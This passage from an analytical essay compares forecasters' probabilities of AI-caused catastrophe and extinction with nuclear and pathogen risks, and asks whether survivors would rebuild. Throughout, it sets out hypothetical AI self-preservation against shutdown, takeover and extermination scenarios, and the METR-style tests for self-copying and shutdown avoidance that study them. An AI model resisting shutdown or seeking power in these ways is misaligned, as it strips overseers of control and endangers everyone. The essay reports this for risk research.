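| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 | 8% | 0.55% | 15 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 | 0.85% | 0.01% | 85 |

The experts' 0.09% for non-human causes comes from Wash Park Prophet, which gives no matching extinction forecast.

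Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, points out that superforecasters and specialists both gave AI extinction just over five times the probability of nuclear extinction. For catastrophe, however, AI experts gave AI a higher probability than nuclear experts gave nuclear catastrophe, while superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one.

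A danger with a high ratio can still kill billions of people. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which estimated that famine after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people. Another modelling team expects less soot in the atmosphere and less severe effects. A forecaster who believed the higher estimate could still give extinction a tiny probability, because nearly 3 billion people would survive.

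The medians are not enough to determine which danger the superforecasters expected to kill more people. Depending on how many people die in catastrophes short of extinction, their nuclear forecasts imply between 37 million and 320 million expected deaths by 2100. Their AI forecasts imply between 44 million and 170 million, which is within the nuclear range.

In the post on humanity's long-run future, Williams reports that both groups answered another XPT question by giving about a 6% chance that world production of primary crops would fall by at least 70% within three years by 2100. Most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. If nearly every such famine would count as a catastrophe, these famines would make up about two thirds of the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe from all causes. Losing 70% of crops could easily starve billions, so this is some evidence that the superforecasters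 didn't expect most catastrophes to kill just over 10% of people. It tells us little about AI, which forecasters mentioned only as one of several other possible causes.

The nuclear experts' catastrophe forecast was twice the superforecasters', but their extinction forecast was 7.4 times as high. On a log scale, disagreement about how deadly a catastrophe would be accounts for about 65% of the gap over nuclear extinction, compared with 16% for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

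Three groups of experts nearly agreed on the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 but differed much more on how likely it was to lead to extinction. Nuclear specialists, experts in other fields and general existential-risk experts all put the probability of catastrophe between 7.24% and 8%. Their median forecasts for extinction were 0.55%, 0.19% and 0.7% respectively, giving catastrophe-to-extinction ratios of 15, 42 and 10.

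The pathogen ratios are the least reliable in the table. According to Williams, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell by an order of magnitude between the surveys before and after the tournament, while their catastrophe forecast stayed about the same. Their earlier ratio must therefore have been nearer 10 than 80, which is much closer to the ratio for AI. The biorisk experts' ratio of 3 is based on the median of seven answers to each question. It is still a reason not to treat AI as unique, since these specialists thought an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity had a one in three chance of killing almost everyone.

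### Does a low ratio imply a deliberate cause?

One explanation for AI's low ratio is that an AI system could change its strategy when survivors hide, which a virus or a warhead can't do. In the nuclear discussions, forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on remote Pacific islands would be unlikely targets. An AI system trying to kill everyone could search for them.

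The difference between natural and engineered pathogens fits this explanation. Among superforecasters, the ratio falls from 560 for natural pathogens to 80 for engineered ones, and among biorisk experts it falls from 85 to 3. *Extinction of the human species* finds no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the primary cause of extinction, because the disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Someone designing a pathogen could try to combine those properties. Williams also suggests that some biorisk experts may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. If so, part of their concern about engineered pathogens is concern about AI, and the two low ratios are not independent evidence.

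But a danger can have a low ratio without having intentions. The superforecasters' ratio for non-human causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, was 12, far below the ratio for nuclear weapons. A danger has a low ratio if it seldom causes disasters of intermediate size, even if extinction is also rare. An asteroid large enough to kill a tenth of humanity might not have to be much larger to threaten everyone.

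AI might also kill without trying to. The review describes a system that changes the Earth's environment for its own purposes and causes extinction because it is indifferent to human survival. Hadshar lists four reasons XPT teams gave why AI might have an incentive to cause a catastrophe. Only one, preventing people from shutting it down, involves acting against humans as such. In the others, AI uses up resources that people need, makes the planet uninhabitable or fights other AI systems with humans caught in between. In all these scenarios, the cause of the deaths continues to operate after the first billion people die.

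A low ratio can also come from a minority of extremely deadly events. Suppose that 84% of AI catastrophes resemble nuclear catastrophes and end in extinction 1.9% of the time, as the superforecasters' medians imply for nuclear weapons, while the other 16% always end in extinction. The overall share is then 18%, which is what their AI medians imply. Someone with this view would expect five out of six AI catastrophes to be wars or accidents with many survivors, so it would be wrong to say that person believes AI catastrophes generally involve an enemy that hunts people down.

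Answers from people outside the tournament give another reason for caution. FRI's survey of college graduates found medians of 10% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2% for nuclear extinction, a ratio of 5. That is lower than the superforecasters' ratio for AI, though presumably few graduates thought nuclear weapons would adapt to human defences. They may have been reluctant to write a number below 1%. Similarly, the earlier AI risk estimates that FRI showed to superforecasters could have raised their extinction forecasts for AI.

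The contrast between AI and nuclear weapons is still too large to dismiss. The same 88 superforecasters answered both sets of questions in the same tournament, using the same definitions. For the AI ratio to match the nuclear ratio of 54, their AI extinction forecast would have to be about 0.04% instead of 0.38%. Most plausibly, they saw some route to extinction from AI that is mostly absent for nuclear weapons. The medians don't show whether that route involves intention, indifference or just greater power.

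### Paired forecasts from outside the tournament

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) used three thresholds instead of two. It asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median answers for superintelligent AI were 10% for at least 1 million deaths, 5% for at least 1 billion and 5% for human extinction. For weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, which would build devices atom by atom, they were 25%, 10% and 5%.

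Taken literally, the AI medians imply that any superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone, and that half of the disasters with at least a million deaths would end in extinction. This is close to a two-peaked distribution, with one peak below a billion deaths and the other at extinction. The nanotechnology answers look more like a distribution in which higher death tolls are less likely, although extinction is still half as likely as a billion deaths.

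The survey was informal, and the medians are all multiples of 5%, so the last two AI answers may be equal only because of rounding. Someone who thought the chances were 6% and 4% might have written 5% for both. The survey's question was also narrower than the XPT's, which counted wars started by much simpler systems. Counting those wars would raise the catastrophe forecast more than the extinction forecast.

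Metaculus forecasters gave probabilities between those of the superforecasters and the domain experts. According to the figures Hadshar quoted in 2023, they gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would reduce the population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance that it would reduce it by at least 95%. The ratio is 2.1, less than half of the superforecasters' 5.6. But the more severe Metaculus outcome falls short of extinction, since it could leave up to 400 million survivors.

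How much that matters depends on the shape of the severity distribution. If the superforecasters' beliefs followed the power law in deaths, they would have given a 0.40% chance of a 95% loss, for a ratio of 5.4. If they followed the power law in survivors, they would have given 1.5%, for a ratio of 1.4. The Metaculus ratio lies between these values, so the published figures can't show whether its forecasters expected AI catastrophes to be deadlier than the superforecasters did.

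Metaculus also asked which danger would be responsible if a global catastrophe happened. Mandel reports that the answers in July 2023 were 41% for AI, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for human-made climate change or geoengineering, and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 109%, which is possible because different people answered each question. In the XPT, AI made up 24% of the superforecasters' median risk of catastrophe from all causes, and nuclear weapons made up 44%.

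Some of that difference may be due to timing. The Metaculus estimate for AI stayed between 20% and 30% from September 2019 to September 2022, close to the superforecasters' figure, and ranged from 30% to 50% afterwards. The XPT closed just before ChatGPT's release, and the Metaculus pair dates from after it, so the difference between their ratios may reflect a change of opinion over time as well as a difference between the groups.

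One pair of estimates in Hadshar's comparison comes from a single person, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, so comparing them doesn't involve dividing one group median by another. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities: that people could build AI systems capable of planning and seeking power by 2070 (65%), that they would have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe versions would be much harder to build (40%), and that some systems would then seek power in ways that did more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). The product is about 14%. He put the probability of existential catastrophe at 5%, so he thought such a disaster had a little over a one in three chance of becoming existential.

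That is a real conditional probability, but it concerns different events. A disaster could cost $1 trillion without killing anyone, so the lower threshold is far easier to reach than the XPT's. The upper threshold is easier too, because an existential catastrophe could leave billions of people alive under permanent AI control. Carlsmith's ratio of 2.7 therefore cannot be compared with the XPT's in terms of deaths, even though his pair of estimates is the only one of these that certainly describes what somebody believed.

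## The forecasters' arguments about whether anyone would survive

The forecasters' teams wrote summaries that describe several ways AI might kill nearly everyone, along with reasons to doubt them. Hadshar quotes nine teams, numbered 336 to 344, and notes whether each passage came from the catastrophe question or the extinction question. All the quoted passages about people in remote places came from the extinction question, so the teams treated survival as a separate issue from whether AI would cause a disaster.

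### Arguments that lower both forecasts

Many of the teams' objections apply to AI dangers of any size. Some teams doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, and Team 336 recalled bold predictions that had not come true, such as those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Team 341 expected hostile states, protesters and criminals to hold AI back by corrupting its training data or sabotaging its server farms. Other forecasters trusted regulation, built-in fail-safes or AI systems that keep each other in check. These arguments are reasons to lower the forecasts for both catastrophe and extinction, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

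Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of an AI-triggered war that leaves survivors and a 1% chance of extinction, which she thinks only AGI could cause. Her catastrophe forecast, which includes both, is 3%, and extinction makes up a third of it. If she decides that AGI is half as likely, her extinction forecast falls to 0.5%, a fifth of her new catastrophe forecast of 2.5%. If she instead halves the chance of war because she decides that armed forces will keep AI away from nuclear weapons, her extinction forecast stays at 1%, but that is now half of her catastrophe forecast of 2%.

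Team 344 expected that kind of restraint. It argued that AI's speed would bring no benefit because nuclear warfare has built-in delays, and that a misread sensor could be disastrous. The team made this argument about extinction, but it applies mainly to disasters with survivors. Team 338 expected armed forces to give AI a larger role because they want to decide faster when they suspect a nuclear attack.

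Events have since weakened the argument that AI progress would be slow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models scored much higher than participants expected on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given the MMLU result a probability of 7.2%, and domain experts 25%. Forecasters who had relied on slow progress should now raise their forecasts of both catastrophe and extinction, but the results have little bearing on whether people in remote places would survive.

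### People too scattered to kill

Some forecasters argued that people in remote places would be hard to wipe out. Team 344 noted that two million people live in the Sahara, one of the most hostile places on Earth, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that do not depend on the rest of civilisation. To cause extinction in the XPT's sense, AI would have to kill at least 99.75% of the Sahara's population as well as nearly everyone else. Team 338 added that nuclear weapons and pathogens would do most of their damage in crowded cities, and that the remaining isolated groups would become harder and harder to eradicate.

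Team 342 went further, arguing that a single fully isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive even the most extreme bioweapon. The species may survive that way, but the XPT would still count a world with only 300 people left as extinction. If the ten thousand uncontacted people were the only survivors, the outcome would count as extinction once just over half of them died.

Scattered groups protect much better against extinction if their fates are independent. Suppose everyone has died except for 100 isolated communities of 1,000 people each. If each community independently has a 10% chance of survival, the chance that fewer than five survive, leaving fewer than 5,000 people, is about 2%. If instead a single cause either kills or spares them all, with a 10% chance of sparing them, each community's chance of survival is the same but the chance of extinction is 90%.

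Several teams described AI changing the whole planet, in which case living somewhere remote would not protect people. In Team 338's example, AI lowers the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Even the Sahara's inhabitants would suffocate, without AI having to find them. Team 343 imagined AI cooling the Earth because computers run better at lower temperatures, and Team 341 imagined it turning all of the Earth's matter into computing power. None of the quoted teams estimated how long such a change would take or whether people could stop it.

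The RAND research that Vermeer described in Scientific American covered planetary change in more detail. Vermeer's team tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out. The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons, because people are too dispersed for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to target them all directly, and the warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland. The main obstacle to extinction by engineered pathogens was that some communities would isolate themselves. But a few hundred million tons of the most potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

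Vermeer concludes that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, have people willing to help it and hide its actions, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. This supports the forecasters who thought extinction required intent. However, the RAND researchers asked only whether an attempt to kill everyone could succeed, so their question did not cover extinction as a side effect of other goals, such as the loss of oxygen in Team 338's example.

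### The cost of finding the last few thousand

Team 339 thought that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. According to this argument, tracking down the survivors would take so many resources that AI would have to make extinction an explicit goal.

Team 338 recorded the reply that AGI could develop technologies that nobody has yet thought of. This challenges the premise about the effort required, since a search for survivors that would exhaust an army might be easy with better machines. The reply is hard to weigh, because an unknown technology could make almost anything possible. It also depends on the AI having a motive, because an AI that gains nothing from extermination would have no reason to attempt it, even if it were easy.

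### Whether AI would have a reason to do it

Several teams thought AI would gain nothing by killing every last person. Team 339 doubted that even a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips, would search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would have no reason to see those people as a threat either. Team 343 argued that AI would not bother to exterminate the world's raccoons, and thought the same applied to people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea. Team 337 asked why AI would confine itself to the Earth's resources when space has far more.

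Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned participants in FRI's follow-up study used an animal example to argue for the opposite conclusion, pointing to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

Teams 338 and 341 replied that AI might see humanity as a threat and remove it. This is the missing motive, but it applies much more strongly to engineers and armies than to a village without electricity. Nate Soares extends it to all of humanity in the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. A remote tribe could not build a superintelligence soon, though its descendants might. One reader objected that even several AI guards for every human would take a trivial share of a superintelligence's resources.

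Team 342 suggested that rival AI systems might wipe people out while fighting over control of the future, even if no AI had a reason to kill them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in a comment on Soares's essay. A single AI in full control would lose almost nothing by growing a few days more slowly to spare people, but an AI at war could lose most of its share to a faster rival. Christiano considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Such a war might still leave a few islands untouched, so it threatens everyone only if the weapons or the race for resources damage the whole planet.

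Most of the arguments for survival assume that remote people will live unless AI has a reason to kill them. Soares assumes instead that they will die unless it has a reason to save them, because an AI that was completely indifferent to people and kept expanding would eventually take the sunlight they depend on. If that is right, their survival depends on how much the AI would have to give up to leave them somewhere to live, rather than on how hard it would be to hunt down the last few thousand.

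In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very weak preference for human survival could therefore be enough for an AI to spare people, unless it is impatient or racing against rivals. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that such weak motives exist and are sufficient. Soares is more pessimistic. He thinks making AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as making it safe.

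Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that an AI takeover would cause human extinction. Industrial expansion, which could kill everyone without AI targeting people, accounts for 15 of those percentage points. The rest is divided between killing during the takeover and AI that wants to kill people.

### Whether states could fight back

An AI that had decided to kill everyone would still need chips, mines and robot factories. Team 336 argued that while trying to get them, the AI would have to face the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers. The team made this argument about extinction, but it also supports a lower forecast for catastrophe, because those forces might stop the AI before it had killed a tenth of humanity.

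Team 338's reply about unknown technologies also applies here, because armed forces cannot prepare for weapons nobody has imagined. Resistance might even make extinction more likely once a conflict begins. John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to end in either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because humans would fight back instead of dying passively as industry expanded. An AI that loses early may kill few people, while one that defeats nuclear-armed states has a reason to ensure they can never fight it again. If Levin is right, resistance would make catastrophes with many survivors rarer and bring the catastrophe and extinction forecasts closer together.

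### What the arguments predict

If extinction requires either a determined effort to kill everyone or a change to the whole planet, an accident or human misuse of AI should be much less likely to cause extinction than catastrophe. The two probabilities should be closer for a superhuman AI that is hostile to people, or indifferent to them and able to transform the Earth.

FRI did not ask about these causes separately, but a simple model shows which mixtures of them would fit the medians. Suppose that 1% of catastrophes from accidents and misuse end in extinction. If a fraction s of all AI catastrophes come from hostile or indifferent superhuman AI, and a fraction h of those end in extinction, then

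implied extinction share = s × h + (1 − s) × 1%.

For three values of h, the table gives the value of s that matches each group's medians.

| Chance that a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI ends in extinction (h) | Superforecasters, 2050 | Superforecasters, 2100 | AI experts, 2050 | AI experts, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 17% | 21% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% | 34% | 43% | 49% |
| 25% | 13% | 70% | 88% | 100% |

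The numbers fit the prediction if h is fairly high. In this model, h must be at least 25% to match the experts' medians for 2100, and higher if they expected any of the catastrophes to come from accidents or misuse. For superforecasters, the fraction of catastrophes caused by superhuman AI, s, rises more than fivefold between 2050 and 2100, which fits the late dates they gave for AGI. But this is a weak test, because many other combinations of s and h would also match the medians.

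The median forecasts are hard to reconcile with the strongest claims on either side. If most superforecasters had thought it nearly impossible to kill the last few thousand people, extinction should have made up about 2% of their catastrophe forecast for AI, as it did for nuclear weapons, rather than 18%. If most experts had agreed with Soares about indifferent AI, and had expected such AI to cause most catastrophes, their implied extinction share should have been above half instead of 25%.

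Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction given a takeover, so it matches the experts' share only by coincidence. Some takeovers would kill few people, so the chance of extinction must be higher among those that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Another commenter on Soares's essay gave a 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two in three chance that a takeover that deadly would kill everyone, which leaves a one in three chance of survivors. The commenter later judged both outcomes less likely.

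### Who held which view

The team summaries usually don't show whether a superforecaster or an expert made a given argument. By the later stages, the teams contained both, and their summaries mostly refer to "optimists", "pessimists" or members with lower forecasts. Team 341, however, attributed one argument on the catastrophe question to its AI expert, who argued that an AI that tampered with its own reward would have to stop people from shutting it down, and that this would probably be catastrophic for humanity. The argument doesn't show whether the expert thought anyone would survive.

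The experts' medians also imply that three in four catastrophes by 2100 would leave survivors, so the argument about raccoons can't simply be attributed to the superforecasters and the one about the loss of oxygen to the experts. An expert could accept everything the teams wrote about the Sahara and still give extinction a 3% chance if they thought a catastrophe was likely enough. Rosenberg and colleagues found that concerned and sceptical people disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for advanced AI, but they had recruited those participants because their views on AI risk were so far apart.

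## Survival, collapse and recovery

A forecaster who expects some people to survive an AI catastrophe may still doubt that they would ever rebuild. Readers can slide from one belief to the other in four steps:

1. Most of the AI catastrophes that the XPT's medians imply do not become extinctions by 2100.
2. People therefore survive them.
3. Survivors rebuild.
4. So the forecasters expected humanity to recover.

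The medians support the first two steps if we read them as one person's beliefs. On that reading, the chance that humanity survives an AI catastrophe until 2100 is about 82% for superforecasters and 75% for AI experts. But the XPT had no question about the third step, and the conclusion depends on it:

P(recovery | catastrophe) = P(survival | catastrophe) × P(recovery | survival).

| Chance that survivors rebuild | Recovery, from superforecasters' medians | Recovery, from AI experts' medians |
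|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 75% |
| 90% | 74% | 68% |
| 50% | 41% | 38% |
| 10% | 8% | 8% |

The survival figures are only upper limits on how often each group expected recovery, so they don't show which group was more hopeful about it. If the experts gave survivors a 90% chance of rebuilding and the superforecasters gave them 50%, the experts would expect recovery after 68% of catastrophes and the superforecasters after 41%.

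Even the ceilings are slightly too low, because the XPT counts some cases as extinction in which a few thousand people survive and might recover. If such cases made up a tenth of the superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI, their ceiling would rise from 82% to 84%.

The meaning of "recovery" also depends on the death toll, which the XPT did not record. A disaster that kills 10% of people might leave every city and power station standing. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to its original size in about 11 years. A disaster that leaves 10,000 people alive would end industrial civilisation, and their descendants would have to rebuild it from scratch.

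### Forecasts of humanity's long-run future

In two other questions with much longer time horizons, FRI asked XPT participants when humans would go extinct and how many people would be born from 2023 onwards. Williams reports the median answers, along with those from FRI's survey of college graduates.

| Group | Year of extinction | 90% range | Future births | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 15,000 | 2250 to 1,640,000 | 500 billion | 11.7 billion to 100 trillion |
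| Experts in all fields | 6261 | 2080 to 4,750,000 | 135 billion | 6.19 billion to 170 trillion |
| College graduates | 2500 | – | 9 billion | – |

The superforecasters' range starts at 2250, which suggests they saw about a 5% chance of extinction before then. Their median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 9%. If one person held both views, at most five of those nine percentage points could lead to extinction by 2250, so humanity would have at least a four-in-nine chance of surviving such a catastrophe for 150 years past the XPT's last deadline.

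This is some evidence that superforecasters expected survival to last, but it does not apply to AI. Their 2.13% forecast for AI catastrophe is smaller than the 5%, so they could consistently have believed that every AI catastrophe would end in extinction by 2250.

The birth forecasts are an ambiguous measure of recovery. The superforecasters' medians work out at about 39 million births a year until the year 15,000, and the experts' at about 32 million a year until 6261, compared with about 130 million a year now. Forecasters could have given such low numbers because they expected a long collapse, since a world of foragers can feed far fewer people than an industrial one, or because they expected families to keep getting smaller.

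Each of these averages is also one median divided by another, and participants reached their answers in different ways. Most combined a birth rate with their forecast of how long humanity would last. Others used the Doomsday Argument, which estimates how many people will ever live from the number who have lived so far. One participant recalled someone giving a number below 100.

An early extinction date does not necessarily mean a disaster. The questions counted only biological humans, so humans would be extinct if people gradually became post-human, even if they had never failed to recover from a collapse. Teams disagreed about whether technology would lead to post-human beings.

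### Why a permanent collapse matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second prevents all future generations from living. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* presents this argument as a reason to study whether humanity could rebuild.

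The superforecasters' median forecast was 500 billion future births, about 60 times the number of people now alive. Extinction today would prevent all of them, but most would also be lost if the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people remained a tiny population forever. Parfit's comparison therefore depends on what the surviving 1% go on to do. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. For both Parfit and Ord, the crucial question is whether humanity recovers, whereas the XPT defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

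### Would survivors rebuild?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez examined three disasters and assumed that each one shut down industrial food, water and power systems worldwide.

| Immediate deaths | Other damage | Survivors | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
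| 90% | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Survivors would first live on supplies left in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez expects this "grace period" to last between one and ten years, long enough for many people to learn to farm or fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Even if half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million people would have the skills and resources to survive.

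There are also discouraging historical cases. More than 100 well-equipped members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted successfully for thousands of years. Rodriguez answers that a disaster would leave many separate groups in different places, and all of them would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. If 8 million survivors were split into 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction would be only about 1 in 3,000, even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out. With eight groups of a million and the same 99% chance for each, the chance of extinction would be 92%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of a million would be almost certain to die out.

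Rodriguez acknowledges that these calculations assume independent fates and so may understate the risk. She also calls the research a first step. Her section on the first years after a collapse is based on five to ten hours of work with popular books, newspaper articles and expert interviews.

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The XPT's extinction threshold of 5,000 is just below this range. Suppose humanity eventually dies out if a catastrophe leaves fewer than 80,000 survivors, and survives otherwise. If the superforecasters' forecasts follow a power law in the number of survivors, 25% of AI catastrophes would then end in extinction, instead of 18% under the XPT's threshold. If they follow a power law in deaths, the figure would stay at 18%, because almost no catastrophe would leave between 5,000 and 80,000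 survivors.

None of this shows that survivors would rebuild. Rodriguez's article covers extinction within about a generation and sets aside the possibility of centuries of technological stagnation, so a world of farmers with no electricity would count as survival.

In the 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), Rodriguez went on to argue that recovery was more likely than people might expect, and that as few as 300 people could restore the population. At 1% growth a year, 300 people would need about 1,700 years to become 8 billion. At 0.1%, they would need about 17,000 years, and the population would still be below 8 billion at the superforecasters' median date for extinction.

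In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also thinks recovery is likely, but worries that a society without easily mined coal would struggle to industrialise again. His view is not fully independent evidence, because he gave guidance and feedback on Rodriguez's project.

Past collapses are harder to apply to a global one. P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse* describes a collection that includes Haydn Belfield's chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk. The contributors find that many of the processes that weakened earlier civilisations still operate. But Rodriguez notes that while many societies never recovered, humanity as a whole did well because it consisted of many separate groups. A global collapse would leave no unaffected neighbours to trade with or learn from.

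### If the AI is still running

Most of this literature considers disasters that eventually end. Rodriguez expects people to need unusual farming methods for at most a decade after a nuclear winter, and a pandemic runs out of people to infect. But an AI system might still be operating when the survivors start to rebuild.

How well Rodriguez's arguments apply to an AI catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. If a military AI starts a nuclear war by mistake, the war may also destroy the data centres and power stations that the AI needs. The survivors would then face the same problems as after any other nuclear war, so the arguments would apply with little change.

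Her arguments are much weaker if AI keeps control of factories and weapons. Survivors could not count on a grace period if machines were using the same fuel, land and equipment. Separate settlements would no longer survive or fail independently, because one AI could reach them all. Early humans survived ice ages without modern technology, but they never lived alongside something far more capable than themselves.

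A lasting danger can also stop a recovery that is otherwise going well. Suppose rebuilding takes 300 years, and each year the AI has a 1% chance of permanently stopping it. The chance of finishing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of finishing is about 74%. A forecaster could therefore be confident that people would survive the initial disaster but still expect them never to rebuild.

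An AI might leave survivors alone until they tried to rebuild advanced technology. If Soares's argument about rival superintelligences is right, the AI would have a strong reason to stop a farming village's descendants from building a chip factory. People would then survive without recovering, but this outcome would look like a success in the XPT's data as long as more than 5,000 of them remained.

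If an AI had even a slight preference for keeping people alive, as Greenblatt thinks likely, it might feed and protect the survivors until there were 8 billion people again. The population would have recovered, but people would still have no control over their future.

In FRI's follow-up study, Rosenberg and colleagues quote a participant who lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to AI takeovers that do not quickly kill everyone. The participant tentatively gave a 10% chance of a takeover without extinction. One of their examples was an AI that preserves humans in order to trade with distant aliens.

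### FRI's follow-up study

FRI ran the study in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had each put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and expected each to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%.

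The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Pairs from opposite sides met by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and continued the argument on an online forum. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

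| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the study, so their revisions may have had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. In a final survey, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

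Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

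Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, on average, partly because people would draw different conclusions from the same result. Most participants would become more worried if METR found these abilities, but one concerned participant would cut their forecast from 60% to 3%. They thought an AI willing to reveal such abilities in a test would probably share human goals.

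Many sceptics also assumed that extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, while many concerned participants assumed that survival would require a long series of things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned side has to rely on longer theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with history. History supports the sceptics less on the question of recovery after an AI takeover, because every past recovery happened in a world without advanced AI.

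### Counting a collapse that never ends

The follow-up's questions came closer to covering recovery than the XPT's did, because a collapse could count as an existential catastrophe even if many people survived. World output would have to stay below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its 2022 level, for a million years. A billion people producing $1,000 each a year would be exactly at the limit. A few hundred million subsistence farmers would be below it, and their world would count if it did not industrialise again in that time.

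The clause changed at least one sceptic's forecast. This participant had first focused on the words "million years", then realised that a disaster before 2100 could count even if the last survivors died in 2120 or 2220. This was one of several reasons the participant raised a forecast of 0.1%. The participant later lowered the forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that such a low world output implied the deaths of at least 85% of people.

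Two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Wesley and Blake, discussed the same clause on a call. Wesley, from the concerned group, pointed out that hunter-gatherers in Papua New Guinea might survive in large numbers and the outcome might still count as a collapse, because they would produce so little. Blake, a sceptic, replied that they would have to stay in that condition for a million years.

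Blake's forecasts can also be compared without combining different people's answers. Blake estimated a 1.5% chance of a terrible disaster well short of extinction and a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe. If every existential catastrophe would also count as such a disaster, Blake's estimates imply at least a 93% chance that humanity would avoid both extinction and permanent collapse after one. That is close to a belief in recovery, but in a very modest sense, since the recovery could follow half a million years of poverty.

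For the groups as a whole, the nearest comparison is a question on whether AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. Dividing each group's median for existential catastrophe by its median on this question gives 12% for sceptics and about 63% for the concerned group. The medians therefore imply that, if AI killed that many people, the chance of avoiding extinction or permanent collapse would be 88% for sceptics and about 37% for the concerned group.

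These are ratios of medians, and they depend on the assumption that nearly all existential catastrophes would kill people that quickly. They still suggest that the groups disagreed about what would follow a disaster. The concerned group's forecast for existential catastrophe was 167 times the sceptics'. On a log scale, about two thirds of that difference comes from the chance of mass deaths and one third from the chance that those deaths would lead to an existential catastrophe.

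### Other outcomes, up to the year 3023

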